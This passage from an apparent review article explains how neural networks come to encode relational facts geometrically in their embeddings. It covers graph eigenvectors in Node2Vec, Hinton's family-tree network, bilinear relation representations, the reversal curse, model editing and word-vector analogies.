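Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied an even simpler model to see where the information about distant nodes could come from. The model is based on Node2Vec, a method for representing the nodes of a graph as vectors. It consists only of an embedding table, so it has no separate matrix in which to store a lookup table. The score for two nodes is the dot product of their embeddings, and training raises the scores of linked pairs relative to other pairs.

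Take the smallest interesting path-star, with two arms of two nodes each. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 for each linked pair:

| | Leaf A | First A | Root | First B | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Root | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaf B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying by this matrix replaces the value at each node with the sum of its neighbours' values. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that keeps its shape when this happens and is only multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue. This graph has five:

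| Eigenvalue | Leaf A | First A | Root | First B | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1.73 | 1 | −1.73 | 2 | −1.73 | 1 |

The first pattern is positive everywhere and doesn't distinguish the arms. The second is 1 on one arm and −1 on the other, which is the distinction path-finding requires. If each node's embedding were just its value in the second pattern, leaf A's product would be 1 with first A and −1 with first B, even though leaf A has no direct link to the root or to any node on the other arm. The matrix lists only direct links, but the pattern depends on all of them together.

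Powers of the matrix show why the top patterns carry information about distance. The n-th power counts the n-step walks between each pair of nodes, and its eigenvalues are the original ones raised to the n-th power. Linking every node to itself first lets a walk pause and adds 1 to every original eigenvalue. The fourth power then has eigenvalues of about 55.7, 16, 1, 0 and 0.3, so the first two patterns dominate. There are 12 four-step walks from leaf A to first A and 4 from leaf A to first B, and the first two patterns alone give 12.04 and 4.04. An embedding that keeps only the top patterns therefore contains a good summary of which nodes are within a few links of each other.

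The remaining question is why training would drop the other patterns. Many earlier theories assume that the embeddings have too few dimensions to keep every pattern, or that a penalty removes the weak ones. The Node2Vec model had 100 dimensions for graphs of about 15 nodes, and no penalty, but it still ended up using only a few patterns (two on the ring).

In the simplest version of the model, each training step changes the embedding table V by

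ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and A is the adjacency matrix. D⁻¹A divides each row of A by that node's number of links, which gives the correct probabilities for its neighbours. P contains the model's current predicted probabilities. If the embeddings start out long and random, each node's dot product with itself is by far its largest, so the model predicts that every node is its own neighbour, and P is close to the identity matrix.

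For a ring of 15 nodes, C then starts as A − 2I, where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvectors are waves around the ring. The smoothest wave shrinks at a rate of 0.17 and the most jagged at 3.96, about 23 times as fast. As the jagged waves disappear, neighbouring embeddings become more alike, and the model moves probability from each node to its neighbours. This pushes the shrinking rates towards zero. The rates for the smoothest waves reach zero first, so those waves stop shrinking while the others continue to fade. One cosine and one sine remain, and together they form a circle. Networks learn the same shape for modular addition, and here it comes from only a list of which nodes are adjacent.

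The argument is not a complete proof because it assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but could not explain. They also warn that very long training may leave only a pattern with nearly the same value at every node. When Poveda trained a Node2Vec model on a 17-node path-star for 10,000 epochs, its embeddings moved further from the graph's eigenvectors. The original experiments stopped after 2,000 steps, so this may be the decline that Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn about. However, Poveda used a different measure of alignment and doesn't treat the result as a contradiction.

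### What this leaves unexplained in transformers

The Node2Vec analysis explains which geometry forms when a lookup table is unavailable, but not why a transformer, which could use a lookup table, forms a geometry at all. The small transformers' embeddings resemble the Node2Vec ones but are messier. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that transformers combine a geometric memory with some associative storage, but they have no way to measure how much of each a deep network uses.

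A large number of arms poses another difficulty. In a path-star with d arms, the patterns that distinguish the arms come in groups of d − 1 with the same eigenvalue. With two arms, each group has one pattern, but with 10,000 arms it has 9,999 equally strong ones, and the model may have only 384 dimensions. Saying that the network keeps the few smoothest patterns therefore doesn't fully describe what it learns. The network could still give each arm a nearly separate direction, because a space of a few hundred dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular vectors, but nobody has derived that training produces this arrangement.

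Deeper networks also learn patterns that Node2Vec can't. Some of these have negative eigenvalues, such as the fourth row of the table above. In them, neighbouring nodes have embeddings that are far apart while nodes two links apart are close together, so the plot zigzags. These patterns keep the model from predicting that a node is its own neighbour. With only the two top patterns, scaled to length 1 and weighted by their eigenvalues, first A would score 0.68 with itself and 0.5 with each of its neighbours. Adding the negative patterns lowers its score with itself to 0 and raises its score with each neighbour to 1. When the researchers included links from each node to itself in the training data, the zigzags mostly disappeared.

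The role of reverse links is also unclear. On the large path-star, the training data has to include the reverse of each link, such as "461 33" for "33 461". The transformer did badly at producing paths in either direction when trained on forward links only. With reverse links only, it could produce paths from the leaf back to the root, which requires recalling just one link at a time, but not from the root to the leaf. On small graphs, however, a geometry formed even when every link appeared in one direction only. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't tell whether the large model needs the reverse links to build the arrangement or to use it.

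### Facts about many relations

A graph of this kind has one relation, "is next to", whereas ordinary facts involve many, such as a person's birthplace, occupation and native language. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, extend the idea to N subjects and R relations, where each relation randomly assigns every subject a different answer from a shared list. The model receives a subject and a relation and must produce the answer.

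They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all N × R facts with embeddings of only 6R log N + 1 dimensions. Their construction divides a subject's embedding into R blocks, each containing a code for one of the answers. The relation token determines which block the feed-forward layer lets through. The length of a code that can distinguish N answers grows with the logarithm of N. For example, 12 binary digits are enough for 4,096 answers, and 13 are enough for twice as many. Real embeddings need a little more than this because the network must distinguish the codes using dot products.

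The size of each embedding grows logarithmically, but the table still has a row for every subject, so the total number of parameters grows slightly faster than N. According to the paper, this total is similar to what a lookup table needs. The rest of the network can be smaller because it no longer has to hold the facts.

The embedding dimension that trained networks need grows as predicted. With eight relations, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With trainable embeddings, this dimension increased by a roughly constant amount each time the number of subjects doubled. With frozen random embeddings and a feed-forward layer of fixed width, it grew about in proportion to the number of subjects.

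Their evidence that the network uses the arrangement is better than any for the path-star. After training, they replaced all the facts with new random ones, calculated the embedding each subject would need to encode its new answers, and put these embeddings into the network without changing anything else. The feed-forward layer correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts, which it had never processed. It could not have done this if it had stored the original facts. It had evidently learned to select whichever answer the relation asks for.

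Networks with too few dimensions also make the kind of mistakes the theory predicts. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, about 80% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as someone's birthplace when the question asked for their occupation. By chance, this would happen 0.37% of the time.

None of this is relational generalisation, because the facts are random and training includes every one of them, so there is nothing to infer. The closest equivalent to path-finding is a chain such as "the mother of the wife of x". Ravfogel and colleagues give two constructions for answering a chain of k relations without writing down intermediate steps. One needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows with N × R, and the other needs embeddings whose size grows with Rᵏ. With 16 relations there are 4,096 chains of three, and in the second construction a subject's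 embedding needs room for the answer to each. They prove that something close to this trade-off is unavoidable. The problem disappears if the model can write down each intermediate answer, because it can then look up that answer's embedding for the next step.

The path-star avoids this limit because all the nodes on an arm share the same first node, so one code per arm is enough no matter how many links separate the leaf from the root. Success on the path-star is therefore weak evidence that geometry would help with long chains of unrelated facts.

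A geometric memory may also have drawbacks. Scores that reflect distance in the graph are less exact than a table, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that models might produce links that don't exist, or that correcting one fact might disturb others. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) describes something like the first problem. As training went on, transformers that had learned a graph increasingly skipped the nodes connecting one cluster to another and jumped straight between clusters along links that were not in the graph. The embeddings may be responsible, but such shortcuts could also arise in later layers.

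In pretrained language models the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models to predict facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages from the vector at the last token of the name. They scored the probes by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect probe scores 1. For people, the score was 0.44 from the token embeddings and 0.69 from the best layer. Across the five models, the best layers were generally between half and four-fifths of the way through. Part of the information is therefore available before the first layer, but the layers add a good deal. For names of several tokens they would have to, because the last token's embedding doesn't depend on the tokens before it.

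## Family relations, reversed facts and edited facts

If Victoria is Colin's mother and James is her husband, James is probably Colin's father. Unlike random facts about birthplaces and jobs, family facts constrain one another, so a model that has learned most of them could work out the rest. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used such facts to show that a network could find useful embeddings by itself. In earlier demonstrations of this kind of generalisation, the experimenter chose similar patterns for similar concepts in advance.

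### Hinton's two families

Hinton drew up an English family tree and an Italian one, with 12 people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together they contain 104 facts, expressed with 12 relationship terms such as father, niece and aunt. Hinton trained a network on 100 of these facts and tested it on the other four.

Each person has one input unit, so the inputs don't encode any similarity between people. That unit connects to a group of six units, and the weights on these six connections act as the person's token embedding. The relationship terms connect to a separate group of six units. A layer of 12 units combines the two groups and connects to another layer of six, which connects to 24 output units, one per person.

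Six numbers are enough to give each person an arbitrary code, since five on-off units could already tell 32 people apart. But after 1,500 passes through the training facts, several units encoded recognisable properties that none of those facts mention. One unit responded mainly to nationality. Most of the others did not respond to it, so each English person had nearly the same embedding as their Italian counterpart. A second unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

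None of the six units encoded the person's sex. Hinton suggests this is because the relationship term already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units served only to predict it.

Features like these allow what Hinton calls micro-inferences. A husband and wife belong to the same generation, so if the first person is old and the term is "husband", the answer must also be old. One unit can apply this rule to every couple in both trees. Together, nationality, generation, branch and sex narrow the 24 people down to one or two.

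Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It got all four test questions right the first time and three the second. Memorised pairings could not have helped, because in training the person in each test question had appeared only with answers other than the right one. The test is tiny, though, and the network generalises much worse when many more facts are missing from training.

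In every test case, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. A network that relies on these embeddings should make this kind of error, since counterparts differ in little besides nationality. Hinton did not alter the embeddings to test whether the network relies on them. He trained the network with weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, so the published weights don't show whether the same features would have formed without it.

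### Descendants inside a cone

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) trained small feed-forward networks on the Kennedy, Nehru-Gandhi and Rothschild family trees. Given the embeddings of two people, each network had to predict whether one was a descendant of the other. In many runs the embeddings formed what the researchers call a cone. All of a person's descendants lay inside a wedge with its tip at that person, and the wedge had the same shape and direction for everyone.

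A change of coordinates can make the edges of the wedge horizontal and vertical. Person j then counts as a descendant of person i if both of j's coordinates are smaller:

p(i, j) = σ(xᵢ − xⱼ) · σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)

where σ is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Suppose Ada has two children, Ben and Cleo, and Ben has two, Dan and Eve. These positions work:

| Person | x | y | Ancestors |
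|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 5 | none |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | Ada |
| Cleo | 1 | 4 | Ada |
| Dan | 3 | 1 | Ben, Ada |
| Eve | 2 | 2 | Ben, Ada |

A single line would have to put either Ben or Cleo above the other. With two coordinates, each can be ahead on one, so neither is above the other. The rule is also transitive. If Dan is below Ben on both coordinates and Ben is below Ada on both, Dan is below Ada too, even if training never paired Dan with Ada. Two coordinates are enough for a tree of any size, as long as each person has only one listed parent.

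Baek and colleagues started from 200 random initialisations per tree and analysed the runs that fitted the training data perfectly within 3,000 steps. They then fitted a change of coordinates, replaced the trained network with the cone rule, and measured how well the rule worked on the embeddings.

| Tree | Runs that fitted the training data | Runs at least 99% accurate with the cone rule |
|---|---|---|
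| Kennedy | 123 | 57 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 |

The paper presents the cone as a hint that networks converge on universal representations, but fewer than half of the successful Kennedy runs passed this test. The researchers do not report whether runs with a cone did better on unseen pairs than runs without one, which they would need to do to show even that the cone is correlated with generalisation.

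If all the embeddings started at zero instead of at random points, childless siblings such as Dan and Eve could end up with the same embedding. They have the same ancestors and no descendants, so if training covered the same pairs for both, every step would move them identically. Training would still separate Ada and Ben, because their answers differ. Hinton had noticed the same problem with units that start out identical, and avoided it by using small random weights.

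The overlap would not cause errors for this relation. If Dan and Eve were both at (2.5, 1.5), they would still be inside Ben's and Ada's wedges and outside Cleo's. The rule would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that either is descended from the other, which counts as a "no". But the network could not answer any question that requires telling them apart.

Baek and colleagues also trained networks on 18 family relations at once, and those embeddings typically encoded both generation and gender. Hinton's embeddings had no unit for gender, probably because his network receives the word "father" or "mother" as an input. Baek's network has to determine which of the two words applies from the two people's embeddings alone.

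### How much the later layers can memorise

The "starvation" in the 2024 paper's title refers to a hypothesis about why embeddings become organised. Baek and colleagues trained on 75% of the data and varied the size of the network that reads the embeddings. Networks that were too small could not fit the training data, while those that were too large fitted almost all of it but did worse on the held-out data. They infer that a large network can memorise the answers, so training no longer pushes the embeddings into a good arrangement.

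This seems to conflict with the path-finding experiments, in which Noroozizadeh and colleagues found organised embeddings in networks with more than enough capacity to store a lookup table. The two results are compatible if the large family-tree networks had organised embeddings but memorised anyway. A drop in test accuracy alone does not show that their embeddings were disorganised.

### Family trees in pretrained models

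Baek and colleagues found that the hidden states of a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-70B, for members of the Kennedy family matched the small networks' embeddings better than random vectors did. The leading principal component often encoded gender, which is unsurprising because the inputs were first names.

They also joined the early layers of one language model to the later layers of another with a trained linear map. This worked reasonably well between middle layers, but the embedding layer was extremely hard to connect to any other part. Token embeddings in these models therefore differ from later hidden states by much more than a change of coordinates.

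A revised version of the work, *Investigating Representation Universality* (2025), adds an intervention. The researchers give language models a family tree in the prompt and ask questions about it. They use a "cone probe" to look for directions in the hidden states along which the people fit a tree-like arrangement, then use activation patching to test whether those directions affect the answers. They report an effect in all five models.

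This supports the claim that later layers use the information in those directions. It is weaker evidence that they use the wedge, because patching in another person's values would change the answer whatever rule the model applied to them. A more specific test would move Dan to an unoccupied position inside Cleo's wedge and outside Ben's, then check whether the model treats Dan as Cleo's descendant. Because the tree is in the prompt, the model must form the arrangement as it reads. The paper concludes that such questions are hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct representation of a graph would be.

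### Three ways to represent a relation

A model that knows several relations needs to tell them apart and, ideally, connect each one with its reverse. But a language model trained on "A is the parent of B" often fails to infer "B is the child of A", which is known as the reversal curse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* that this failure depends on the geometry of the model's stored representations.

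They compare three possible forms of a relation r, where s is the vector for the subject (say, a woman) and o is the vector for the object (her husband).

- Linear: o ≈ Wᵣs + bᵣ
- Translational: o ≈ s + vᵣ
- Bilinear: sᵀMᵣo ≈ 1 if the fact is true, and 0 if it is false

The translational form adds the same offset to every subject. A mother and father have the same daughter, so if adding the offset to either parent gives the daughter's vector, both parents must have the same vector. The linear form avoids this because a matrix can map two different vectors to the same one. But such a matrix has no inverse to map the daughter back to a particular parent.

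The bilinear form scores a pair of people and does not have to produce a vector. Let the first number in a vector be 1 for a wife and the second be 1 for a husband, so that Ann is (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1). Let the matrix for "husband" have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then

sᵀMo = s₁o₂

which is 1 for the husband of Ann being Bob and 0 for the husband of Bob being Ann. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives its transpose, with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and

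sᵀMᵀo = s₂o₁

This is 1 for the fact that Bob's wife is Ann. The model can therefore use the same matrix for both relations, reading it in a different direction for each.

Ann and Bob are Smiths, and Carla and Dan are a married couple named Jones. The vectors can represent more than one family if each has two extra numbers, (1, 0) for the Smiths and (0, 1) for the Joneses, and the score goes up by one point when these numbers match.

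| Question | Ann | Bob | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband of Ann, using M | 1 | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Wife of Dan, using Mᵀ | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1 |

The matrix contains nothing specific to either family, so a model that learned it from the Smiths could apply it to the Joneses, and could name Dan's wife after learning only that Carla's husband is Dan.

Matrices can also be chained, so multiplying the matrix for "mother" by the matrix for "husband" gives a matrix for "father", provided that each person's vector matches itself much better than it matches anyone else's. This way of representing relations is older than transformers. In *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, Sutskever and Hinton (2008) trained a system to learn matrices for both people and relationships. The system could also learn facts about the relationships, such as that "has husband" and "has wife" are opposites.

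### Learning the reversed facts

Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 families of ten people each. In each family, two couples each have a son and a daughter. A child of one couple marries a child of the other, and they also have a son and a daughter. Each family has 36 facts covering eight relations, written as sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall". For 500 of the families, the researchers left each family's 12 facts about fathers and mothers out of the training text and used them as the test.

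The model can infer these from facts it does have. If Brenda is Curtis's daughter and Curtis is somebody's husband, Curtis is Brenda's father. The other 500 families show how the relations fit together, so the model only has to apply the pattern to new people.

The researchers trained 27 transformers with 12 layers each, using three random seeds for each of nine strengths of weight decay. All of them learned the training facts perfectly. Every model with weight decay below 1 did badly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models got nearly all of them right and others still failed, depending on the seed. Weight decay thus seems to make generalisation possible here without guaranteeing it.

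Kim and colleagues then looked for the three forms in the hidden states at the last token of each name. All ten members of a family share their middle and last names, so they all have the same last token, with the same embedding. Any difference between Emily and Curtis at that token must therefore come from attention to the first name. But first names don't identify a person's family or role either, because each one recurs in dozens of families, in different roles. The structure they report therefore cannot be a property of the token embeddings.

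In models that generalised, the bilinear probe peaked in layers 6 to 9, where it identified the right person more than 95% of the time. The linear and translational probes scored about a third or less, no better than guessing among the three people in a family who fit the relation. The translational probe worked only for husbands and wives, which makes sense because nobody in these families shares a spouse. In models that failed on the missing facts, none of the probes did well overall.

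The comparison between the probes is somewhat uneven, because a bilinear probe has about 800,000 adjustable numbers (896 × 896), compared with 896 for a translational probe. But Kim and colleagues tested all the probes on families that they had not used for fitting, and the bilinear probe failed on the models that failed the task. Those models had the same architecture and training data as the models that succeeded, so there is good evidence that the structure accompanies generalisation.

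The researchers also checked whether the fitted matrices obey the algebra, but the part of this check that uses transposes is weaker than it looks. They report that the transposed "husband" matrix identifies wives. The table of wives is the table of husbands with rows and columns swapped, so probes fitted to the two tables with the same penalty are transposes of each other, whatever the hidden states are. The same is true of "sister" and "brother", because every pair of siblings in this dataset is a boy and a girl. The test therefore shows again that the bilinear probe works, but not that the transformer uses one stored relation in both directions.

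The other half is more informative, because the fitting does not guarantee that the product of two matrices will identify fathers. It did so in the models that generalised, again mainly in layers 6 to 9. This result is still a calculation that the researchers did on vectors read out of the model. They suggest that particular attention heads carry out the bilinear comparison, since attention also scores pairs of vectors through a matrix. They leave interventions on those heads to future work.

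### Edits that carry over

Editing a fact shows more directly which other facts a model connects it to. If a model stores each fact separately, changing who it says Emily's husband is should not change who it says her children's father is, but if it derives both answers from one representation, both should change.

Kim and colleagues changed the husband in a stored fact to another member of the same family by retraining the output weights of a single feed-forward layer on the new sentence. (Their appendix describes the replacement as female, which doesn't fit the relation and may be a mistake.) They made 50 edits per model at each of the 12 layers. They then asked the edited model who the new husband's wife is, who the children's father is, and who the new husband's son and daughter are.

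Both kinds of model learned the new fact almost perfectly. The edit also carried over to the related questions in the models that had generalised to the missing facts, but it rarely did in the others, where it also disturbed more of the unrelated facts.

The carry-over is fairly good evidence that these models compute related answers from something shared. Training on the new husband's name might also make the model more likely to give it as an answer to any question about that family, including who the children's father is, which could explain part of the carry-over. But this would not make the model name the right wife, son or daughter when asked about the new husband. It would also corrupt other answers about the family, which the researchers checked separately.

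It is less certain that the shared property is the bilinear structure. Across models, the best bilinear probe score predicted how well edits carried over, with an R² of 0.939 (where 1 is a perfect fit). But if most models either succeed at everything or fail at everything, they form two tight clusters, which are enough to produce an R² near 1. Any other property that separates the clusters would then predict the carry-over equally well.

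Edits carried over best when made in layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that an edit has to reach the representation while it is forming. But early edits may spread further simply because more layers come after them, which would be true of many kinds of structure.

### Edits that do damage

Hinton pointed out in 1986 that when training changes a network's weights to store something about one concept, it also affects what the network knows about concepts with similar patterns. The reason is visible in a single weight matrix. In plain gradient descent, one step of training on an input vector x changes the matrix by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g depends on the error. For any other input x′, the output therefore changes by the same multiple of

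g(x · x′)

Editing one fact leaves the others unchanged if the vectors are at right angles, as in an idealised associative memory. If the vectors are similar, as they are for neighbours in a geometric memory, the edit affects the other facts too. This is helpful when the neighbours' answers ought to change as well, and harmful otherwise.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied how editing can harm a model, using transformers trained on a synthetic knowledge graph. Editing could break up the arrangement that the model's vectors had taken on from the graph, which they call representation shattering. When this happened, the model also tended to fail on questions other than the edited one. They hypothesise that editing damages a model's other abilities because it distorts the structure those abilities depend on.

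If that is right, it supports the claim that models use the arrangement. But an edit changes the weights, which affect both the vectors and the answers. If an edit to layer 3 changes its output for many people at once, a plot of the hidden states after that layer will look distorted and many answers will be wrong, even if the later layers rely on some property of the vectors unrelated to their arrangement. A larger edit would increase both the distortion and the errors, so a correlation between them does not show whether models use the arrangement either.

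The successful carry-over found by Kim and colleagues is stronger evidence of shared structure than collateral damage is, although it doesn't identify the structure's shape. Many changes can make a model worse, but few would make it name the right wife, son and daughter for someone it has only just learned is a husband.

Patching could test whether the distorted geometry causes the edited model's other errors. Researchers would first replace the hidden states after the edited layer with those from the original model. If the other answers recover, the changes to those hidden states caused the errors. Researchers could then restore only the distances and angles between the vectors for people, leave the rest of the change in place, and see whether the answers still recover. A second control would change the weights by the same amount in a random direction. If this causes as many errors with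 less distortion, the distortion is unlikely to be the main cause.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed only the embeddings, which avoids much of the difficulty because the weights that process them stay the same. No comparable swap is possible for the families in Kim's experiment, where the last tokens of "Emily Scott Wall" and "Curtis Scott Wall" have the same embedding.

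## Analogies between two sets of entities

An analogy question consists of one pair of related items and a second pair with one member missing, as in "man is to king as woman is to what?" If a relation is a fixed offset between embeddings, the missing item can be found with one subtraction and one addition. This translational form did badly on most family relations in Kim's models, but it has a much longer history with word vectors, and Minegishi and colleagues argue that transformers can learn to use it.

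### Arithmetic on word vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running state, on 320 million words of broadcast news. They then took the vectors from its input lookup table, which are token embeddings in the strict sense. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed

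y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with y. For man, king and woman, y was very close to queen. They also generated 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors got almost 40% of these right, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced the faster training methods now known as word2vec. One method learns vectors by predicting which words appear near a given word. They also published 19,544 analogy questions, which became a standard test. They mentioned in a parenthesis that their search for the answer excludes the words in the question.

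In both cases the researchers did the arithmetic themselves. The recurrent network only predicted the next word, so the results show a regularity in its embeddings but don't show whether the network used it.

### Nearness and excluded words

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers matters a great deal. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the formula without this exclusion, so that "woman" could be the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" The nearest word was the third of the three given words ("woman" in this example) in 93% of cases and the second ("king") in another 5%.

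Geometry shows how different the two offsets must be for this to happen. If u is the offset from man to king and v is the offset from woman to queen, the formula gives the point woman + u, while queen is at woman + v. When all the word vectors have the same length, and the two offsets do too, that point is closer to queen than to woman only if the cosine between u and v is above 0.5. Offsets with a cosine of 0.3 are more similar than random directions, which are nearly at right angles in a space of several hundred dimensions, but they are far from equal.

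Excluding the question's words from the possible answers also means that a method can answer correctly by choosing a nearby word. The nearest neighbour of "banana" is quite likely to be "bananas", whatever the offset. Linzen ignored the first pair and answered with the nearest neighbour of the third word, which got 70% of the plurals right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45%. Across all categories, the offset method scored about 60% and the nearest-neighbour method about 24%, so the offsets do contribute, but they account for much less than the headline figure.

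Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% when Linzen reversed the questions and asked for the city given the state. Many cities share one state, so no single offset fits them all. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, even though each country has just one. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the offset model with human judgements and also found that it captured some relations better than others. They attribute part of the failure to constraints that any vector space imposes.

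### Parallelograms from word counts

Next-word prediction does not require offsets to agree even roughly, so their agreement needs an explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it from how often words appear near each other. The derivation starts from the pointwise mutual information of two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Word-vector methods choose embeddings whose dot products approximately match these values.

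Their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or not, written as +1 and −1. Each attribute affects the word's company independently, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. In the simplest case, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every pair, the mutual information of words i and j is

γ₁aᵢaⱼ + γ₂bᵢbⱼ

where a is the first attribute, b is the second, and each γ measures how strongly that attribute affects which words occur together. Suppose that γ is 0.64 for royalty and 0.09 for sex. The embeddings below then give exactly the right dot products, because 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.3² = 0.09.

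| Word | Royal | Male | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | +1 | (0.8, 0.3) |
| queen | +1 | −1 | (0.8, −0.3) |
| man | −1 | +1 | (−0.8, 0.3) |
| woman | −1 | −1 | (−0.8, −0.3) |

King minus man plus woman equals (0.8, −0.3), the vector for queen. The parallelogram is exact for any values of the two strengths. Without the logarithm, the attributes would multiply instead of adding, and some directions of the embedding space would encode combinations such as "royal and male", which would distort the parallelogram. Korchinski and colleagues found that the logarithm also improved analogies on counts from Wikipedia.

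Analogies can survive even if no sentence contains both members of a pair. The researchers discuss an earlier experiment that removed pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, from the training text, and the offset formula still worked. Their model with eight attributes has 256 words, and 128 pairs differ only in sex. Deleting those pairs changes fewer than 0.4% of the entries in the table of word pairs. King still appears with woman, and with every other word whose co-occurrences depend on sex, so the main patterns in the table hardly change. Noroozizadeh's graph embeddings similarly contain information about unlinked nodes because they come from the dominant patterns of a whole table.

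This is the closest that classic word vectors come to relational generalisation. The theory is a simplification, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge, because a word such as "bank" has several meanings and many attributes are hierarchical. It also explains only where the vectors end up, not what a transformer does with them. Related arguments from language statistics predict that the vectors for months form a circle.

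### A mapping between two sets of made-up entities

Minegishi and colleagues built a task in which the model has to answer the analogy itself. By default there are 20 entities, split into two sets of ten. Within the first set, every ordered pair of entities gets a relation label, drawn at random from 10,000. The second set copies the labels, so each of its entities plays the same role as a counterpart in the first. If France stands in relation 4,071 to Japan, and their counterparts are Paris and Tokyo, then Paris stands in relation 4,071 to Tokyo. (The real entities are arbitrary tokens without names.)

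The model learns from three types of fact:

- An atomic fact is a single labelled link: France, relation 4,071, Japan.
- A compositional fact chains two links and leaves out the entity in the middle: France, relation 4,071, relation 88, Brazil.
- An analogical fact names a counterpart, using a special mapping token f: France, f, Paris.

The model always predicts the last token. Training leaves out 10% of the compositional facts and 10% of the analogical ones, which serve as the two test sets. The default model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 128-dimensional embeddings, trained without weight decay.

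The labels make it possible to infer the held-out counterpart. Each set has 90 ordered pairs and there are 10,000 labels, so a label rarely occurs on more than one pair in a set. Relation 4,071, for example, connects only France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo. A model that has learned these links, and that Japan's counterpart is Tokyo, has enough information to match France with Paris.

With ten counterpart facts and 10% held out, each run has only one test question, which would be weak evidence by itself. But Minegishi and colleagues also trained models on 100 entities. They divided these into two, four or five sets, with a separate mapping token for each set after the first, and the ability appeared every time.

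The model consistently fitted its training facts first, then solved new two-step chains, and only later named the held-out counterparts. Adding more entities delayed naming the counterparts much more than solving the chains. One reason for the gap may be that training includes 90% of the chains but only nine uses of the mapping token.

### When the ability fails to appear, or fades

Naming counterparts is also much more fragile than chaining.

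| Change from the default | New two-step chains | Held-out counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 relation labels | learned | not learned |
| 1,000 relation labels | learned | learned, then lost in some settings |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | learned | learned sooner |
| Weight decay of 1 | learned | not learned |
| Embedding width of 64 | learned more slowly | almost never learned |
| Embedding width of 512 | learned faster | harder to learn |
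| 90% of counterpart facts held out | little affected | not learned |
| Many atomic facts removed | learned | not learned |

With 100 labels, more than half of the pairs in a set share their label with another pair in that set, which makes the label a weaker clue about which entities correspond. The labels together still determine the matching, but the transformer didn't find it. When 90% of the counterpart facts are missing, the model gets only one example of what f means.

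The result for strong weight decay is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which smaller weights improve generalisation. In Kim's family experiment, only models with weight decay of at least 1 inferred the missing parents. Here, weight decay of that strength prevented the inference, while a model without weight decay could make it. The values aren't directly comparable between such different networks, but the effect of weight decay on relational generalisation evidently varies.

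Depth also seemed to lower accuracy, until Minegishi and colleagues tried other learning rates and got high accuracy from deeper models. Their plot of a four-layer model, in which the two sets' embeddings are not aligned, is harder to interpret. The text treats this model as lacking the structure analogies need, while the caption describes it as having acquired the ability. Alignment and success go together if the text is right, but if the caption is right, a transformer can name counterparts without aligned token embeddings. Plots of the deeper models that succeeded at other learning rates would help settle this.

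With 1,000 labels, the model lost the ability gradually. As training went on, the probability of the right counterpart fell and the Dirichlet energy of the embeddings rose. Singh's ordered line faded in the same way, but that model was trained with weight decay and this one was not. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that continued fitting of the training data breaks up the arrangement. Part of the rise in energy may instead come from the embedding vectors growing longer. They call 1,000 a very large number of relations, but their default is ten times larger, so a large number of relations can't be the whole cause.

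### From source to counterpart by addition

Their proposed mechanism has three steps. For the question "France, f", it works as follows.

1. Training has arranged the embeddings so that each entity in the first set lies in a matching position to its counterpart in the second.
2. The attention head at the last position, which holds f, looks back at France and copies information about it.
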